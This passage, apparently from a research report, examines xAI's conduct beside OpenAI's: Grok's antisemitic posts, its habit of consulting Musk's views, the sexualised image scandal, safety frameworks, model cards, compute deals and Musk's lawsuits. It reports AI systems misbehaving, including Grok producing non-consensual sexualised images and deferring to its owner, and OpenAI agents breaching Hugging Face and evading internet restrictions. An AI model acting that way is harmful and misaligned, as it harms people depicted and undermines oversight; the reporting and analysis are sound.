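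xAI's explanation has some support from what it did next. On 15 July it put the "politically incorrect" line back into the system prompt, and no comparable outburst followed. So that line was probably not enough to cause the trouble without the older instructions, especially the one about matching users' tone. But the explanation leaves out why the older instructions existed. Somebody at xAI had written them on purpose, in pursuit of the same contrast with other chatbots that Musk had been advertising since 2023.

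Designing Grok in contrast to other chatbots contributed to the failure because an instruction like "Don't be politically correct" rules out one kind of answer and leaves all the others, whereas "Be accurate about crime statistics" points to a particular kind. A language model follows an instruction by drawing on the text it has learned from, and people who announce that they are politically incorrect and not afraid to offend include many antisemites, as well as comedians and scientists with unpopular results. xAI had tried to narrow the instruction by asking for well-substantiated claims, but Grok could not reliably tell a substantiated claim from one that people on X merely repeated often.

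The contrast with ChatGPT was only part of the cause. A polite chatbot told to imitate its users would also have written offensive posts when replying to offensive users, and not every product built in opposition to ChatGPT ended up praising Hitler. The episode does show that xAI had no good way to find out, before the public did, how far its instructions would push Grok.

The commercial damage was small. The General Services Administration, which buys for the US government, dropped a contract to give its staff access to Grok, but on 14 July the Defense Department announced a contract with xAI worth up to $200 million.

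### Musk's opinions as a source

In the same week, users noticed that Grok 4 often searched X for Musk's posts when they asked its opinion on a contested subject. When a user asked about the conflict in the Middle East without mentioning Musk, Grok 4 displayed that it was looking at his views "to see if they guide the answer". It added that his stance could "provide context, given his influence".

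xAI's response was that nobody had told Grok to do this. The model had reasoned that, as an AI, it had no opinion, but that it was xAI's product and should find out what xAI or Musk thought. xAI then added an instruction that Grok's answers should come from its own analysis and not from the stated beliefs of Musk, xAI or earlier versions of Grok. The explanation is believable, since the published prompt contained no order to consult Musk. It is also not very reassuring, because it means that a model trained to seek the truth had worked out for itself that the owner's opinion was the place to look.

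In February 2025, users found that Grok 3's instructions included a line directing it to ignore all sources claiming that Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Babuschkin, xAI's chief engineer, who had himself worked at OpenAI, said the line had been added without approval by an employee who had come from OpenAI and not yet absorbed xAI's culture.

In April Grok told users that no trustworthy source supported Musk's claim of a "white genocide" in South Africa. A month later it began raising the subject in reply to unrelated questions, and said its creators had instructed it to treat the genocide as real. xAI blamed an "unauthorized modification", fixed it within hours and started publishing Grok's system prompts. It did not name the person responsible in either case.

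In November 2025 users received answers from Grok that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James and could beat Mike Tyson in a boxing match. Musk blamed users for manipulating Grok with trick questions, and many were clearly trying to. None of these incidents proves that Musk ordered anything, but Grok's errors favoured him so often that it is hard to accept that xAI had replaced other companies' biases with a search for the truth.

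### Attacks on Google and Anthropic

Musk made the same complaint about other companies' chatbots. In February 2024 Google's Gemini produced pictures of racially diverse Nazi soldiers, and Google stopped it from generating images of people. Musk wrote that the affair had exposed Google's "insane racist, anti-civilizational programming". Gemini is made by Google DeepMind, the successor to the lab Musk had tried to buy to keep it away from Larry Page.

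Former OpenAI employees, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, founded Anthropic in 2021 because they wanted a lab that put more weight on safety. It is probably the clearest current example of a safety-motivated lab. On 12 February 2026, when Anthropic announced a funding round that valued it at $380 billion, Musk replied on X that its AI "hates Whites & Asians, especially Chinese, heterosexuals and men". He also wrote, "This is misanthropic and evil. Fix it." IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'* quotes the post.

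In both attacks, Musk objected to the political values he saw in the lab's product, as he had with ChatGPT, and not to the lab's concern about the dangers of AI. He accused only OpenAI of also betraying its founder.

### Renting computers to the competition

On 6 May 2026, less than three months after that post, Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, xAI's first data centre in Memphis. Anthropic said the deal would give it more than 300 megawatts of capacity and over 220,000 Nvidia processors within the month, according to Constellation Research's *Anthropic buys all of SpaceX's Colossus 1 data center capacity*. In a post quoted in Neowin's *Anthropic taps SpaceX's Colossus Supercomputer to solve Claude compute crunch* (2026), Musk wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior people from Anthropic to understand what they did "to ensure Claude is good for humanity", and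 that he "was impressed".

More contracts followed, all with SpaceX.

| Customer | Date of agreement | Payment per month | Runs until |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, terms in SpaceX's prospectus | May 2026 | $1.25 billion | May 2029 |
| Anthropic, after later additions | May to October 2026 | About $3.1 billion at full delivery | 2029 |
| Google | June 2026 | $920 million, from October 2026 | June 2029 |
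| Reflection AI, a developer of open models | June 2026 | $150 million, from July 2026 | 2029 |

By July the Anthropic contract covered about 325,000 processors and Google's about 110,000, and together they were worth some $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's 2025 revenue, Fortune (2026) calculated. Google pays more than twice as much per processor, presumably for newer ones. The Next Web reported that Google described the deal as bridge capacity while demand for its business version of Gemini surged. Reflection gets access to advanced chips in Colossus 2, according to Axios' *Open-source AI gets more compute from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's contracts from May also cover capacity there, according to SpaceX's prospectus, which the software developer Willison (2026) quotes.

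These sums are not guaranteed. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) noted in May that either side could end the agreement with 90 days' notice. In a filing before it went public in November, Anthropic disclosed that it would spend at most $120.5 billion and that neither side can cancel before early 2027, after which the 90-day notice term applies again.

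The simplest explanation for Musk's change of heart is that he had idle computers. Harrison Rolfes, an analyst at the research firm PitchBook, told Axios that Grok had never gained enough users to need all of Colossus 1 (*How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). The same article cites a report in The Information that xAI was using only 11% of its chips' potential, though nobody could say how much of the shortfall was due to weak demand and how much to poor engineering. An analyst quoted by Fortune (2026) estimated Grok's revenue at under $1 billion a year, when Anthropic was heading for more than $40 billion. SpaceX also had technical reasons to rent out Colossus 1. According to *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026), Bloomberg found that the company had struggled with delays and mismatched chips when it tried to connect the site to its other data centres. SpaceX was also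 about to go public, which made a paying tenant much better than an expensive, barely used building.

Musk's praise for Anthropic is therefore weak evidence of what he thinks about its safety work, since he would have had good reason to be impressed by almost any tenant. The contracts are better evidence of what he is prepared to do. Three years after founding xAI partly as a counterweight to Google, he was supplying Google with the machines it needed to keep its customers. He had done business with Google despite his fear of it before. Google bought a stake in SpaceX in January 2015, a few months before Altman's first email about OpenAI.

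By November 2026, SpaceX was earning more than half its revenue from leasing computing power to Anthropic and Google, according to Udinmwen (2026), in *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google*, while Musk sidelined projects of his own such as Grok Imagine, the image and video generator. He reportedly renamed his AI engineers' group chat "Sell Compute Because We Can't Compete" (IBTimes UK, *Elon Musk Reportedly Renamed SpaceX AI Engineers' Group Chat*, 2026). He probably meant the name as a goad, but his plans also favoured selling computing power. On 18 November he said that Anthropic would most likely want another 10 gigawatts, several times what SpaceX then had in total. Anthropic had announced no such order, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*.

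### Whom Musk opposes

Musk's decision to provide Anthropic with the computing power it most lacked makes more sense as hostility to OpenAI and to Altman in particular than as opposition to safety-motivated labs or to whichever company was ahead. Ben Pouladian, a technology market researcher quoted by Axios, wrote, "Enemy of my enemy is a compute partner." Anthropic was itself a safety-motivated lab, and it was growing faster than anyone had planned for. The deal strengthened OpenAI's biggest competitor while Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Altman was before a jury.

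That reading has limits, because SpaceX needed a customer with enormous demand and the money to pay, and very few companies besides Anthropic qualified. There are no reports that OpenAI asked for the same capacity, so it is unclear whether Musk would have refused.

Musk accused ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude in turn of political bias. Of the three companies behind them, he could accuse only OpenAI of abandoning a promise of openness, because Google and Anthropic had never presented themselves as open charities. His lawsuit against OpenAI made Grok's own closed weights embarrassing.

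## xAI's safety conduct beside OpenAI's

Musk also disagreed with OpenAI about how to make a very powerful AI safe. On 5 July 2023, a week before xAI opened its website, OpenAI announced a team to work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, because it did not think people could reliably supervise them. Musk proposed giving the system a goal that would lead it to keep humans around.

### The argument from curiosity

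At the Twitter Spaces event that July, Musk said the safest AI would probably be one that was maximally curious and truthful, since to a superintelligence "humanity is much more interesting than not humanity". Fortune (2023) contrasted this with OpenAI's worry about supervision. Musk's reasoning needs four premises:

1. xAI can build a superintelligence whose strongest drive is to understand the universe.
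2. A system with that drive values things according to how interesting they are.
3. A universe with humans in it is more interesting than one without them.
4. A superintelligence that finds humans interesting will keep them alive and treat them well.

Musk also thought that programming morality into an AI would be worse. Somebody would have to decide whose morality to use, and an AI that had learned what "good" means might flip to the opposite. People in the field call this the Waluigi effect, after the Nintendo character who is the reverse of the heroic Luigi. Musk said this risk made him worry about how OpenAI taught its models right and wrong. He called his own plan only the best he could come up with.

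The fourth premise is the weakest. *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* (2023), a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten, points out that many scientists are curious about fruit flies, and that this usually ends badly for the flies. A curious AI might let half of humanity flourish and make the other half suffer as a control group. It might scan everyone, run simulations that need little computing power and dispose of the originals, or it might learn what it wanted to know about people and move on. *More on Some of the Plans We Critiqued in the Book*, an online supplement to Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes the same objection to an AI that cares above all about truth, since keeping humans happy, healthy and free is not an efficient way to produce truths.

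The third premise depends on what counts as interesting. By some formal measures of complexity, random noise is more complex than a human being.

Critics of the first premise doubt that anyone could build such a system. Developers reward an AI for behaving curiously, but many goals produce the same behaviour during training. For example, an AI that wanted to know the position of every atom in the solar system would explore at first, but it might later realise that emptying the solar system would make the task easier. *Maximal Curiousity is Not Useful*, a forum post, adds that making an AI curious is about as hard as giving it human values, so Musk's plan doesn't avoid the difficult part. OpenAI has the same problem with whatever goals it chooses. But *Contra The xAI Alignment Plan* argues that Musk's choice leaves less room for mistakes, because people can tell an obedient AI to stop, whereas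 a curious one has no particular reason to listen.

A defender of Musk could reply that a curious AI would avoid destroying anything it could not recreate, in case it had missed something. But this is only a reason to keep some humans for a while, and the AI could keep them in captivity. Musk has a better case on the Waluigi effect. The blog post dismissed it in 2023 because OpenAI had trained ChatGPT hard against Nazism and the model had never switched to supporting it. In 2025, however, Jan Betley and colleagues reported in *Emergent Misalignment* that after they trained an OpenAI model to write insecure computer code, it also praised Nazis and said that AI should enslave humans. Training can therefore sometimes reverse a model's values, but it could presumably reverse curiosity as well as kindness, so Musk's plan offers no protection.

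xAI's published safety policies hardly use the argument. They describe training models to refuse dangerous requests, to be honest and to obey instructions in a fixed order of priority, which is roughly what the critics had recommended.

### An adviser and a corporate charter

When xAI launched in July 2023, it named Dan Hendrycks as its safety adviser. Two months earlier, his Center for AI Safety had published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, which Altman, Hassabis and Amodei had signed. Hendrycks took a salary of one dollar. As an adviser, he could recommend tests but had no power to stop a release. xAI's later safety policies rely heavily on tests he helped write.

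The other early sign of caution was xAI's charter. Musk had incorporated the company as a public-benefit corporation, but he was its only director at the time, so no other director could hold him to the duty to weigh a public purpose. Nevada records show that xAI had given up the status by 9 May 2024, the month it raised $6 billion. It did not announce the change, which later embarrassed Musk in his case against OpenAI. Anthropic has been a public-benefit corporation since it was founded, and OpenAI turned its for-profit arm into one in October 2025.

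### The safety framework

A safety framework is a developer's published policy on which dangers it tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Anthropic published the first in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December. In May 2024 sixteen companies, including xAI, promised at a summit in Seoul to write their own. By December 2025 twelve companies had done so, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a survey by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models.

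At the Seoul summit, the companies had agreed to publish their safety frameworks by the next summit, which opened in Paris on 10 February 2025. xAI posted a draft that day and promised a finished version within three months, but took six months to publish it.

| Version | Limits that a model must meet before release |
|---|---|
| Drafts, 10 and 20 February 2025 | "X%", with examples such as 15% on a virology test |
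| Final, 20 August 2025 | Answers fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions on biology and chemistry, and lies in fewer than 1 in 2 cases on a test called MASK |
| Revision, 30 December 2025 | The same |
| Revision, 30 June 2026 | No numbers |

The limit on biology and chemistry is sensible. xAI wrote the restricted questions with SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit. It also listed which steps towards a weapon Grok must not help with, such as getting around controls on the sale of materials, and added filters for conversations about them, as xAI (2025) explained in the August version.

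The limit on lying was xAI's only numerical safeguard against losing control of a model. MASK compares what a model says under pressure to lie with what it says when asked neutrally. A model that lied in 49 of 100 cases would have passed. *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, objected that MASK has almost nothing to do with catastrophic risks from misaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals its developers did not intend. A model can be honest under this kind of pressure and still be dangerous, and one that is good at deception might do well on the test. In a later copy of the post, the writer noted that xAI had not replied.

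xAI may not have kept to even this limit. Around the beginning of October 2025, Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model*, for The Information, that xAI had released a model in breach of its own policy within about six weeks of publishing that policy.

The latest version, which xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June 2026, is broader and harder to check. It adds harmful manipulation to the list of dangers. It also commits xAI to proceed with a model only if the company has determined that the risks are acceptable, but does not define "acceptable". The change matters because Grok has become much more capable. xAI's first draft cited an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists on a test of practical laboratory problems, on which Grok 4.5 scored 65.5% in July 2026. xAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) describes the model's knowledge in this field as "sub-threshold" without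 naming a threshold. xAI reports that, with all safeguards on, Grok 4.5 refused 97.9% of dangerous biology questions and 96.7% of chemistry ones. It would probably have met the old limit of 1 in 20, although the questions were different.

xAI's view of hacking changed just as quickly. In August and December 2025 it wrote that its models were still worse at it than a human professional, so ordinary refusals were enough. Six months later it wrote that frontier models could already give attackers meaningful help.

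### System cards and criticism from rival labs

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google usually publish a system card when they release a major model. xAI, which calls them model cards, started late.

| Model | Released | System card |
|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | 4 November 2023 | A brief fact sheet without safety results |
| Grok 2 | August 2024 | None |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | None |
| Grok 4 | 9 July 2025 | 20 August 2025 |
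| Grok 4 Fast | September 2025 | 19 September 2025 |
| Grok 4.1 | 17 November 2025 | 17 November 2025 |
| Grok 4.20 | Early 2026 | 7 April 2026 |
| Grok 4.5 | 8 July 2026 | 14 July 2026 |
| Grok 4.6 | 12 August 2026 | 12 August 2026, corrected five days later |

xAI released Grok 4 the day after Grok's antisemitic posts and published no safety results with it. Researchers rarely criticize a competitor's safety work by name, but two did after this release. Samuel Marks of Anthropic called it "reckless". Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote that he had hesitated to comment because he worked for a competitor, but that xAI's handling of safety was "completely irresponsible". Hendrycks answered that xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, and Fortune (2025) reported that xAI said it had run internal evaluations. That may well be true, but nobody outside the company could check it until the model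 card appeared six weeks later.

The critics' employers had lapses of their own. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, saying it was not a frontier model, and Google published its card for Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks after people could use the model. These were exceptions to the two companies' usual practice. xAI had already released two generations of Grok without a card, so releasing Grok 4 without one was normal for the company.

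xAI now claims on its website to publish detailed cards for each of its frontier models (*Trust & Safety*), which has been broadly true since August 2025. The cards have become much longer, but xAI states that the main purpose of the Grok 4.5 card is to describe what the model can do, and it puts comparisons with rivals on coding and office work before the safety results. The card includes a test of whether Grok can help develop AI, which some researchers consider a very serious risk because it could speed up progress beyond anyone's control. xAI presents a high score on this test as an advantage. It gave several models 29 tasks from its own engineers' work and noted that one of OpenAI's models had refused two.

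xAI also changed its honesty test, and no longer counts answers in which the model is obviously playing a role. Grok 4.5 lied in 0.67% of cases, far below the old limit, but the change means this score can't be compared with earlier ones. The company now treats the score as a "release indicator rather than a pass/fail result". According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), the company also uses another AI model to spot undesirable behaviour during training, and lowers the reward for it. This could make Grok more honest, or only teach it to avoid lies that a test can catch.

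### Voluntary codes and California's laws

| Commitment | xAI | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Signed | Signed | Signed |
| EU code of practice for general AI models, July 2025 | Signed one chapter of three | Signed | Refused |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Signed | Signed | Signed |

xAI signed the EU code's chapter on safety and security but not those on transparency and copyright, which it said would harm innovation. Signing is voluntary, but the EU law behind the code is not. xAI has since published a *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5*, the kind of document that the law requires from every company that offers such a model in Europe. In it, xAI discloses that it trained the model on more than a million hours of video, including clips from X.

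Musk once took a stricter position than OpenAI on a California bill. SB 1047, introduced in 2024, would have required developers of the most expensive models to write safety plans and let the state sue them over catastrophic harm. The advocacy arm of Hendrycks' centre co-sponsored it. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed the bill, while Anthropic judged that its benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks. On 26 August Musk wrote that it was "a tough call" but that California should probably pass the bill, adding that he had advocated regulating AI for more than 20 years. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it a month later.

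Newsom signed a milder bill, SB 53, in September 2025. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious incidents. Anthropic had endorsed it, while Musk did not campaign for it as he had for SB 1047. On 30 December, two days before the law took effect, xAI revised its framework to comply. That same week it sued California over AB 2013, which requires developers to describe their training data, arguing that this would force it to reveal trade secrets.

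SB 53 also requires a developer to publish a report on a new frontier model by the day it releases the model. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) covered the launch of Grok 4.5 on 8 July, and the model's card is dated 14 July. This looks like a breach, but xAI may have published an earlier version of the card or a separate report.

### The sexualised images

In late December 2025, X made it easy for users to have Grok edit any photograph posted on the platform. Within days, people were replying to pictures of women with requests to undress them or put them in bikinis, and Grok publicly posted the resulting pictures, some of which showed children.

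The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group that Musk's company X had once sued, estimated from a sample of 20,000 of Grok's images that Grok had produced about three million sexualised images in eleven days. Around 23,000 of these appeared to show children. An estimate from a sample is uncertain, and the group is critical of Musk, but even a tenth of those numbers would be a very large failure.

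Musk at first treated the trend for bikini pictures as a joke. On 9 January X restricted image generation on the platform to paying users, and on 14 January it announced that Grok would no longer edit photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothes. The same day, Musk said he knew of no naked images of minors made by Grok. In early February Reuters reporters could still get Grok to produce sexualised pictures, even after telling it that the people in them had not consented.

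Regulators moved faster than they had after Grok's antisemitic posts. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok on the weekend of 10 January and later restored access. Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, opened an investigation on 12 January, California's attorney general on 14 January and the European Commission on 26 January. French police searched X's Paris offices on 3 February as part of a wider criminal inquiry. *AI Risk Assessment* (2026), by Common Sense Media, an American nonprofit that reviews technology for families, rated Grok's overall risk "Unacceptable" and criticized its age checks and moderation.

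xAI already had safeguards on paper. In xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), dated a month before the scandal, the company described filters against sexual material involving children. In the version of its safety framework dated 30 December, with the scandal under way, xAI (2025) described public use of Grok on X as a way to discover risks, because staff could watch what happened and respond quickly. Here, strangers had to suffer the harm before xAI could discover it. The framework's numerical limits covered weapons and lying, and had nothing to do with pictures.

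CNN reported that Musk had long been unhappy about "over-censoring" at xAI, and that three members of its small safety staff had recently left. When people asked in February why xAI had no proper safety department, Musk answered that safety was everyone's job and that such a department would merely reassure outsiders. By the spring, SpaceX had named Grok's "spicy" mode as a risk in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, Edser reported in PC Gamer.

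### Independent scorecards

The most detailed comparison comes from the Future of Life Institute, which grades AI companies twice a year. For the *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), seven outside experts looked at 37 indicators in six areas and graded each company from A to F. A score of 4.0 is an A and 2.0 is a C.

| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind | Meta | xAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
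| Overall, December 2025 | 2.67 | 2.31 | 2.08 | 1.10 | 1.17 |
| Overall, July 2026 | 2.66 | 2.28 | 2.01 | 1.32 | 0.65 |
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | C+ | C+ | C+ | D+ | D- |
| Current harms | B- | C | C | D- | F |
| Safety framework | B- | C+ | C | C- | D |
| Plans for existential risk | D+ | D+ | D | F | F |
| Governance and accountability | B | C | C- | D+ | F |
| Information sharing | B+ | B- | B- | D+ | D |

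The area grades are from July 2026, and the first row comes from the institute's *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). xAI fell from fourth place to seventh of nine, ahead of only DeepSeek and Mistral. The reviewers found no evidence of a meaningful safety team, and no procedure by which crossing a threshold would affect whether xAI releases a model.

The institute, which Musk has funded and advised, has no obvious reason to be unfair to him. But xAI's fall is partly due to how the index works. The institute added indicators on serious incidents and military use, and for the first time xAI didn't answer its questionnaire. The reviewers relied mostly on public documents, so a company that publishes little gets low marks even if it does more in private. They also stopped collecting evidence on 3 June 2026, before xAI published its latest framework and the long model cards for Grok 4.5 and 4.6.

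xAI also scored poorly on other scorecards. SaferAI, a French nonprofit, rated companies' risk management in July 2025, before xAI had a final framework. Anthropic scored 35%, OpenAI 33%, Meta 22%, Google DeepMind 20% and xAI 18%. In December 2025, Stanford's transparency index, which measures disclosure, not safety, gave xAI 14 points out of 100, the joint lowest score. According to Stanford CRFM's *xAI Transparency Report*, for example, xAI got no credit for telling users how it trains on their data, because the passage from its privacy policy didn't answer the question.

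xAI was behind the leaders on every one of these measures, but the leaders were not good either. None scored above a C+ overall in the Future of Life Institute's index, and Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development on their own if their models became too dangerous. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) treated that retreat as the main news.

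In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a test of their hacking skills. In August, OpenAI announced a two-week pause in part of its training. In September, it paused training of its most capable models after an agent in training got around restrictions on its internet access. It later shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra.

These failures were more alarming than anything in the table above, and a ranking of safety policies would not have predicted them. They also show OpenAI stopping work to its own disadvantage. Comparing the two companies by known incidents would be unfair to OpenAI in one respect, because a company that tests and publishes less has fewer failures to report.

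### Musk's support for slowing down

On 12 September 2026 Amodei published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, which called for outside evaluators inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would match Anthropic's commitment to admit evaluators. Musk posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI in the post. Nine days later the company released Grok 4.7, which Deutscher (2026) reported under the headline *SpaceX launches Grok 4.7 with long-horizon processing, safety upgrades*.

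The release doesn't make Musk a hypocrite, because Amodei had proposed a coordinated slowdown and nobody had yet organized one. Musk had also said in 2023 that he would pause advanced AI if he could. But he endorsed a general slowdown while his own company kept developing AI, as he had with the pause letter that year.

On 29 September xAI joined Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI in signing President Trump's White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. If xAI keeps its word, the auditor will be its biggest change in safety practice since August 2025. But the accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

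### Where xAI's practices came from

Practices xAI copied from OpenAI are weaker evidence about what would have happened without OpenAI than habits Musk already had. The table gives the most likely origin of each practice and the main reason to doubt it.

| Practice | Likely origin | Reason for doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Curiosity argument | Founder traits and opposition to OpenAI | Musk presented it partly as an answer to OpenAI's methods |
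| Hendrycks as adviser | The wider field of AI safety | Few, since he never worked for OpenAI |
| Adopting public-benefit status | Copied, from OpenAI's 2017 talks or from Anthropic | Musk never explained it |
| Dropping public-benefit status | Undecided | Investors, convenience or indifference would all fit |
| Safety framework | Copied in form, adopted under public pressure and then law | xAI might have written one anyway, but later |
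| System cards | Copied after public criticism, now also required by law | xAI may have planned a card for Grok 4 before the criticism |
| Supporting SB 1047 | Founder traits | OpenAI had opposed the bill five days earlier |
| Resisting rules on training data | Undecided | Meta also refused the EU code, so ordinary self-interest is enough |
| Permissive image tools | Opposition to other chatbots and founder traits | Commercial pressure to attract users |
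| Releasing first and documenting later | Founder traits | A company in a hurry to catch up might do the same |
| White House accord | Public and political pressure | Musk had just called for more caution |

The evidence of copying is strongest for the framework, because xAI cites its sources there. xAI measures flattery with a test that Anthropic introduced, and takes its rule about which instructions a model should obey first from a paper by OpenAI researchers. The December 2025 version also refers to good practice from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft founded. MASK and the tests of knowledge about weapons come largely from Hendrycks and his collaborators, so xAI could have had those without OpenAI.

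The law also influenced xAI's safety policy. In August 2025 xAI defined a catastrophe as more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage. In December it replaced this with the definition in California's SB 53, which starts at 50 people killed or seriously injured. The June 2026 version of the policy covers the same four dangers as the EU's code, and xAI adopted it about a month before the EU could start enforcing its rules for models like xAI's. These laws were partly modelled on what Anthropic and OpenAI had been doing voluntarily, so the two companies indirectly influenced even what xAI did to comply with the law.

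xAI's opposition to its rivals is clearest in what it promises not to do. It wrote in the model card for Grok 4.5 that it does not restrict legitimate uses of the model and never silently switches users to a weaker one. Anthropic was probably one of the targets, because xAI noted in its later card for Grok 4.6 that Anthropic's Fable 5 ran "with fallback", meaning another model could take over. Opposition to excessive caution had become a selling point for xAI, as opposition to political correctness had been in 2023.

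The image scandal is the hardest case to classify and the most important, because it did the most harm to people outside the industry. Musk disliked moderation before he ran an AI company and had loosened it at Twitter after buying the company in 2022, which points to founder traits. But xAI also advertised Grok as the chatbot that would do what ChatGPT refused to, and it needed to give people a reason to switch. If Musk had built the first popular image generator, with no cautious rival to mock and no competitor to catch up with, he might have been just as permissive. He might also have faced the first public outcry, before anyone else had shown which safeguards to build.

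## The lawsuits and the bid for OpenAI

Between February 2024 and September 2025, Musk and his companies filed four lawsuits against OpenAI. In February 2025, he also led an attempt to buy it.

| Suit | Plaintiffs | Filed | Position in late November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| State suit over OpenAI's founding promises | Musk | 29 February 2024 | Musk withdrew it in June 2024 |
| Federal suit, *Musk v. Altman* | Musk, later also xAI and Zilis | 5 August 2024 | Musk lost on the charity claims in May 2026; no reported ruling on the competition claims or OpenAI's counterclaims |
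| Antitrust suit in Texas | X and xAI | 25 August 2025 | Apple settled in September 2026; trial against OpenAI due on 15 March 2027 |
| Trade-secret suit | xAI | September 2025 | xAI lost in June 2026 and appealed |

### A promise without a contract

Musk filed his first suit in a California state court in San Francisco. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had broken a "founding agreement" to run OpenAI as a nonprofit and share its technology. Nobody had signed such an agreement. His lawyers based the claim on OpenAI's certificate of incorporation and on emails, including one from June 2015 in which Musk told Altman he agreed "on all". He asked the court to order OpenAI to make its research public, and to rule that GPT-4 was already AGI, because Microsoft's licence did not cover AGI.

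OpenAI replied by publishing emails from the 2017 talks, in which Musk had supported a for-profit company. He dropped the suit on 11 June 2024, the day before a hearing on OpenAI's request to dismiss it. The American Bazaar reported that he gave no reason.

Eight weeks later Musk sued again, this time in federal court, and added accusations of fraud and racketeering. He claimed that Altman and Brockman had pretended to share his fear of AI so that he would pay for a lab they meant to turn into a business. A plaintiff can prove fraud without a signed contract but has to show what the other side intended when it made its promises, which is why Brockman's private journal mattered so much to Musk's lawyers.

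### Why xAI became a plaintiff

On 14 November 2024 Musk filed an amended complaint with 26 claims and added xAI as a plaintiff. He needed xAI for the new antitrust claims because a private party can sue under US antitrust law only over a competitive injury of its own, and Musk as an individual did not compete with OpenAI. Judge Gonzalez Rogers later wrote that "Musk himself is not xAI" and ruled that he could not bring the main antitrust claim himself.

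xAI's alleged injury concerned investors. After OpenAI raised money in October 2024, newspapers reported that it had asked its backers not to fund certain rivals. xAI called this a "fund no competitors" edict and argued that OpenAI and Microsoft had organized a boycott.

Musk also added other parties to the lawsuit. Zilis, who had sat on OpenAI's board until March 2023, sued on behalf of the nonprofit. The new defendants were Reid Hoffman, Microsoft, a Microsoft employee who had been an observer on OpenAI's board, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta. Musk wanted Bonta on his side because state attorneys general have the main responsibility for making charities keep to their purposes. He listed Bonta as a defendant only because Bonta had not yet responded to the invitation to join him.

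About two weeks later, the plaintiffs asked for a preliminary injunction, an order that would bind OpenAI until the trial. It would have barred OpenAI from discouraging investment in rivals, benefiting from shared directors or sensitive information through Microsoft, or converting to a for-profit company. It would also have barred OpenAI's nonprofit from doing business with any entity in which a defendant had a material financial interest. Read literally, that included OpenAI's own for-profit arm, because Microsoft, a defendant, had invested in it. In the same motion, Musk's lawyers described xAI as a public-benefit corporation he had started in 2023, although it had given up that status by May 2024.

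Gonzalez Rogers refused the injunction on 4 March 2025 in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). xAI had relied on three newspaper articles to prove that the edict existed, and admitted that it could not produce a sworn statement from any investor. It later submitted one from its finance chief, who said that an investor in OpenAI had told him it would not invest in xAI because of the edict. The judge disregarded his statement because it was late, and considered such second-hand reports hearsay anyway. Altman swore that OpenAI had only warned some investors that they would lose access to its confidential information if they made non-passive investments in a competitor. xAI also failed to show irreparable harm, since it had raised more than $11 billion, some of it from OpenAI's investors.

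The charity claim did better. It depended on whether Musk's donations had created a charitable trust, which would mean the recipient could use the money only for a stated public purpose. The judge called that question "a toss-up", which was not enough for an injunction. But Law360 reported that she thought the potential harm to the public serious enough to offer a trial on this claim in the autumn of 2025. She warned that the case as a whole might not be ready until 2027 or 2028.

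### The $97.4 billion bid

On 10 February 2025, while the judge was still considering the injunction, Musk's lawyer Marc Toberoff gave OpenAI's board a $97.4 billion offer for all the nonprofit's assets, including its control of the for-profit arm. The bidders included xAI and investment firms such as Valor Equity Partners and Baron Capital. The Wall Street Journal reported that xAI might merge with OpenAI if the bid succeeded. Altman replied on X that OpenAI would buy Twitter for $9.74 billion, and the board unanimously rejected the bid four days later.

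The bid could hurt OpenAI even if it failed. In December 2024 OpenAI had announced a plan for its nonprofit to give up control of the business in exchange for shares. A charity's directors must get a fair price for what it gives up, and a $97.4 billion offer would have made a low price harder to defend.

Two days after making the offer, Musk told the court that he would withdraw it if the board stopped the conversion, so he may have cared more about blocking OpenAI's plan than about buying the company. OpenAI pointed out the contradiction in asking a judge to keep the charity's assets out of private hands while offering to buy them with a group of private investors. Musk had also approached Mark Zuckerberg about helping to finance the bid, according to a court filing from August 2025, but neither Zuckerberg nor his company, Meta, signed up.

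In April 2025 OpenAI filed counterclaims that accused Musk of unfair competition and of interfering with its business prospects. It called the bid a sham and part of a campaign of harassment. Musk asked the judge to dismiss or postpone the counterclaims, but she refused in August, according to PYMNTS's *Judge Lets OpenAI’s Harassment Claims Against Musk Proceed*.

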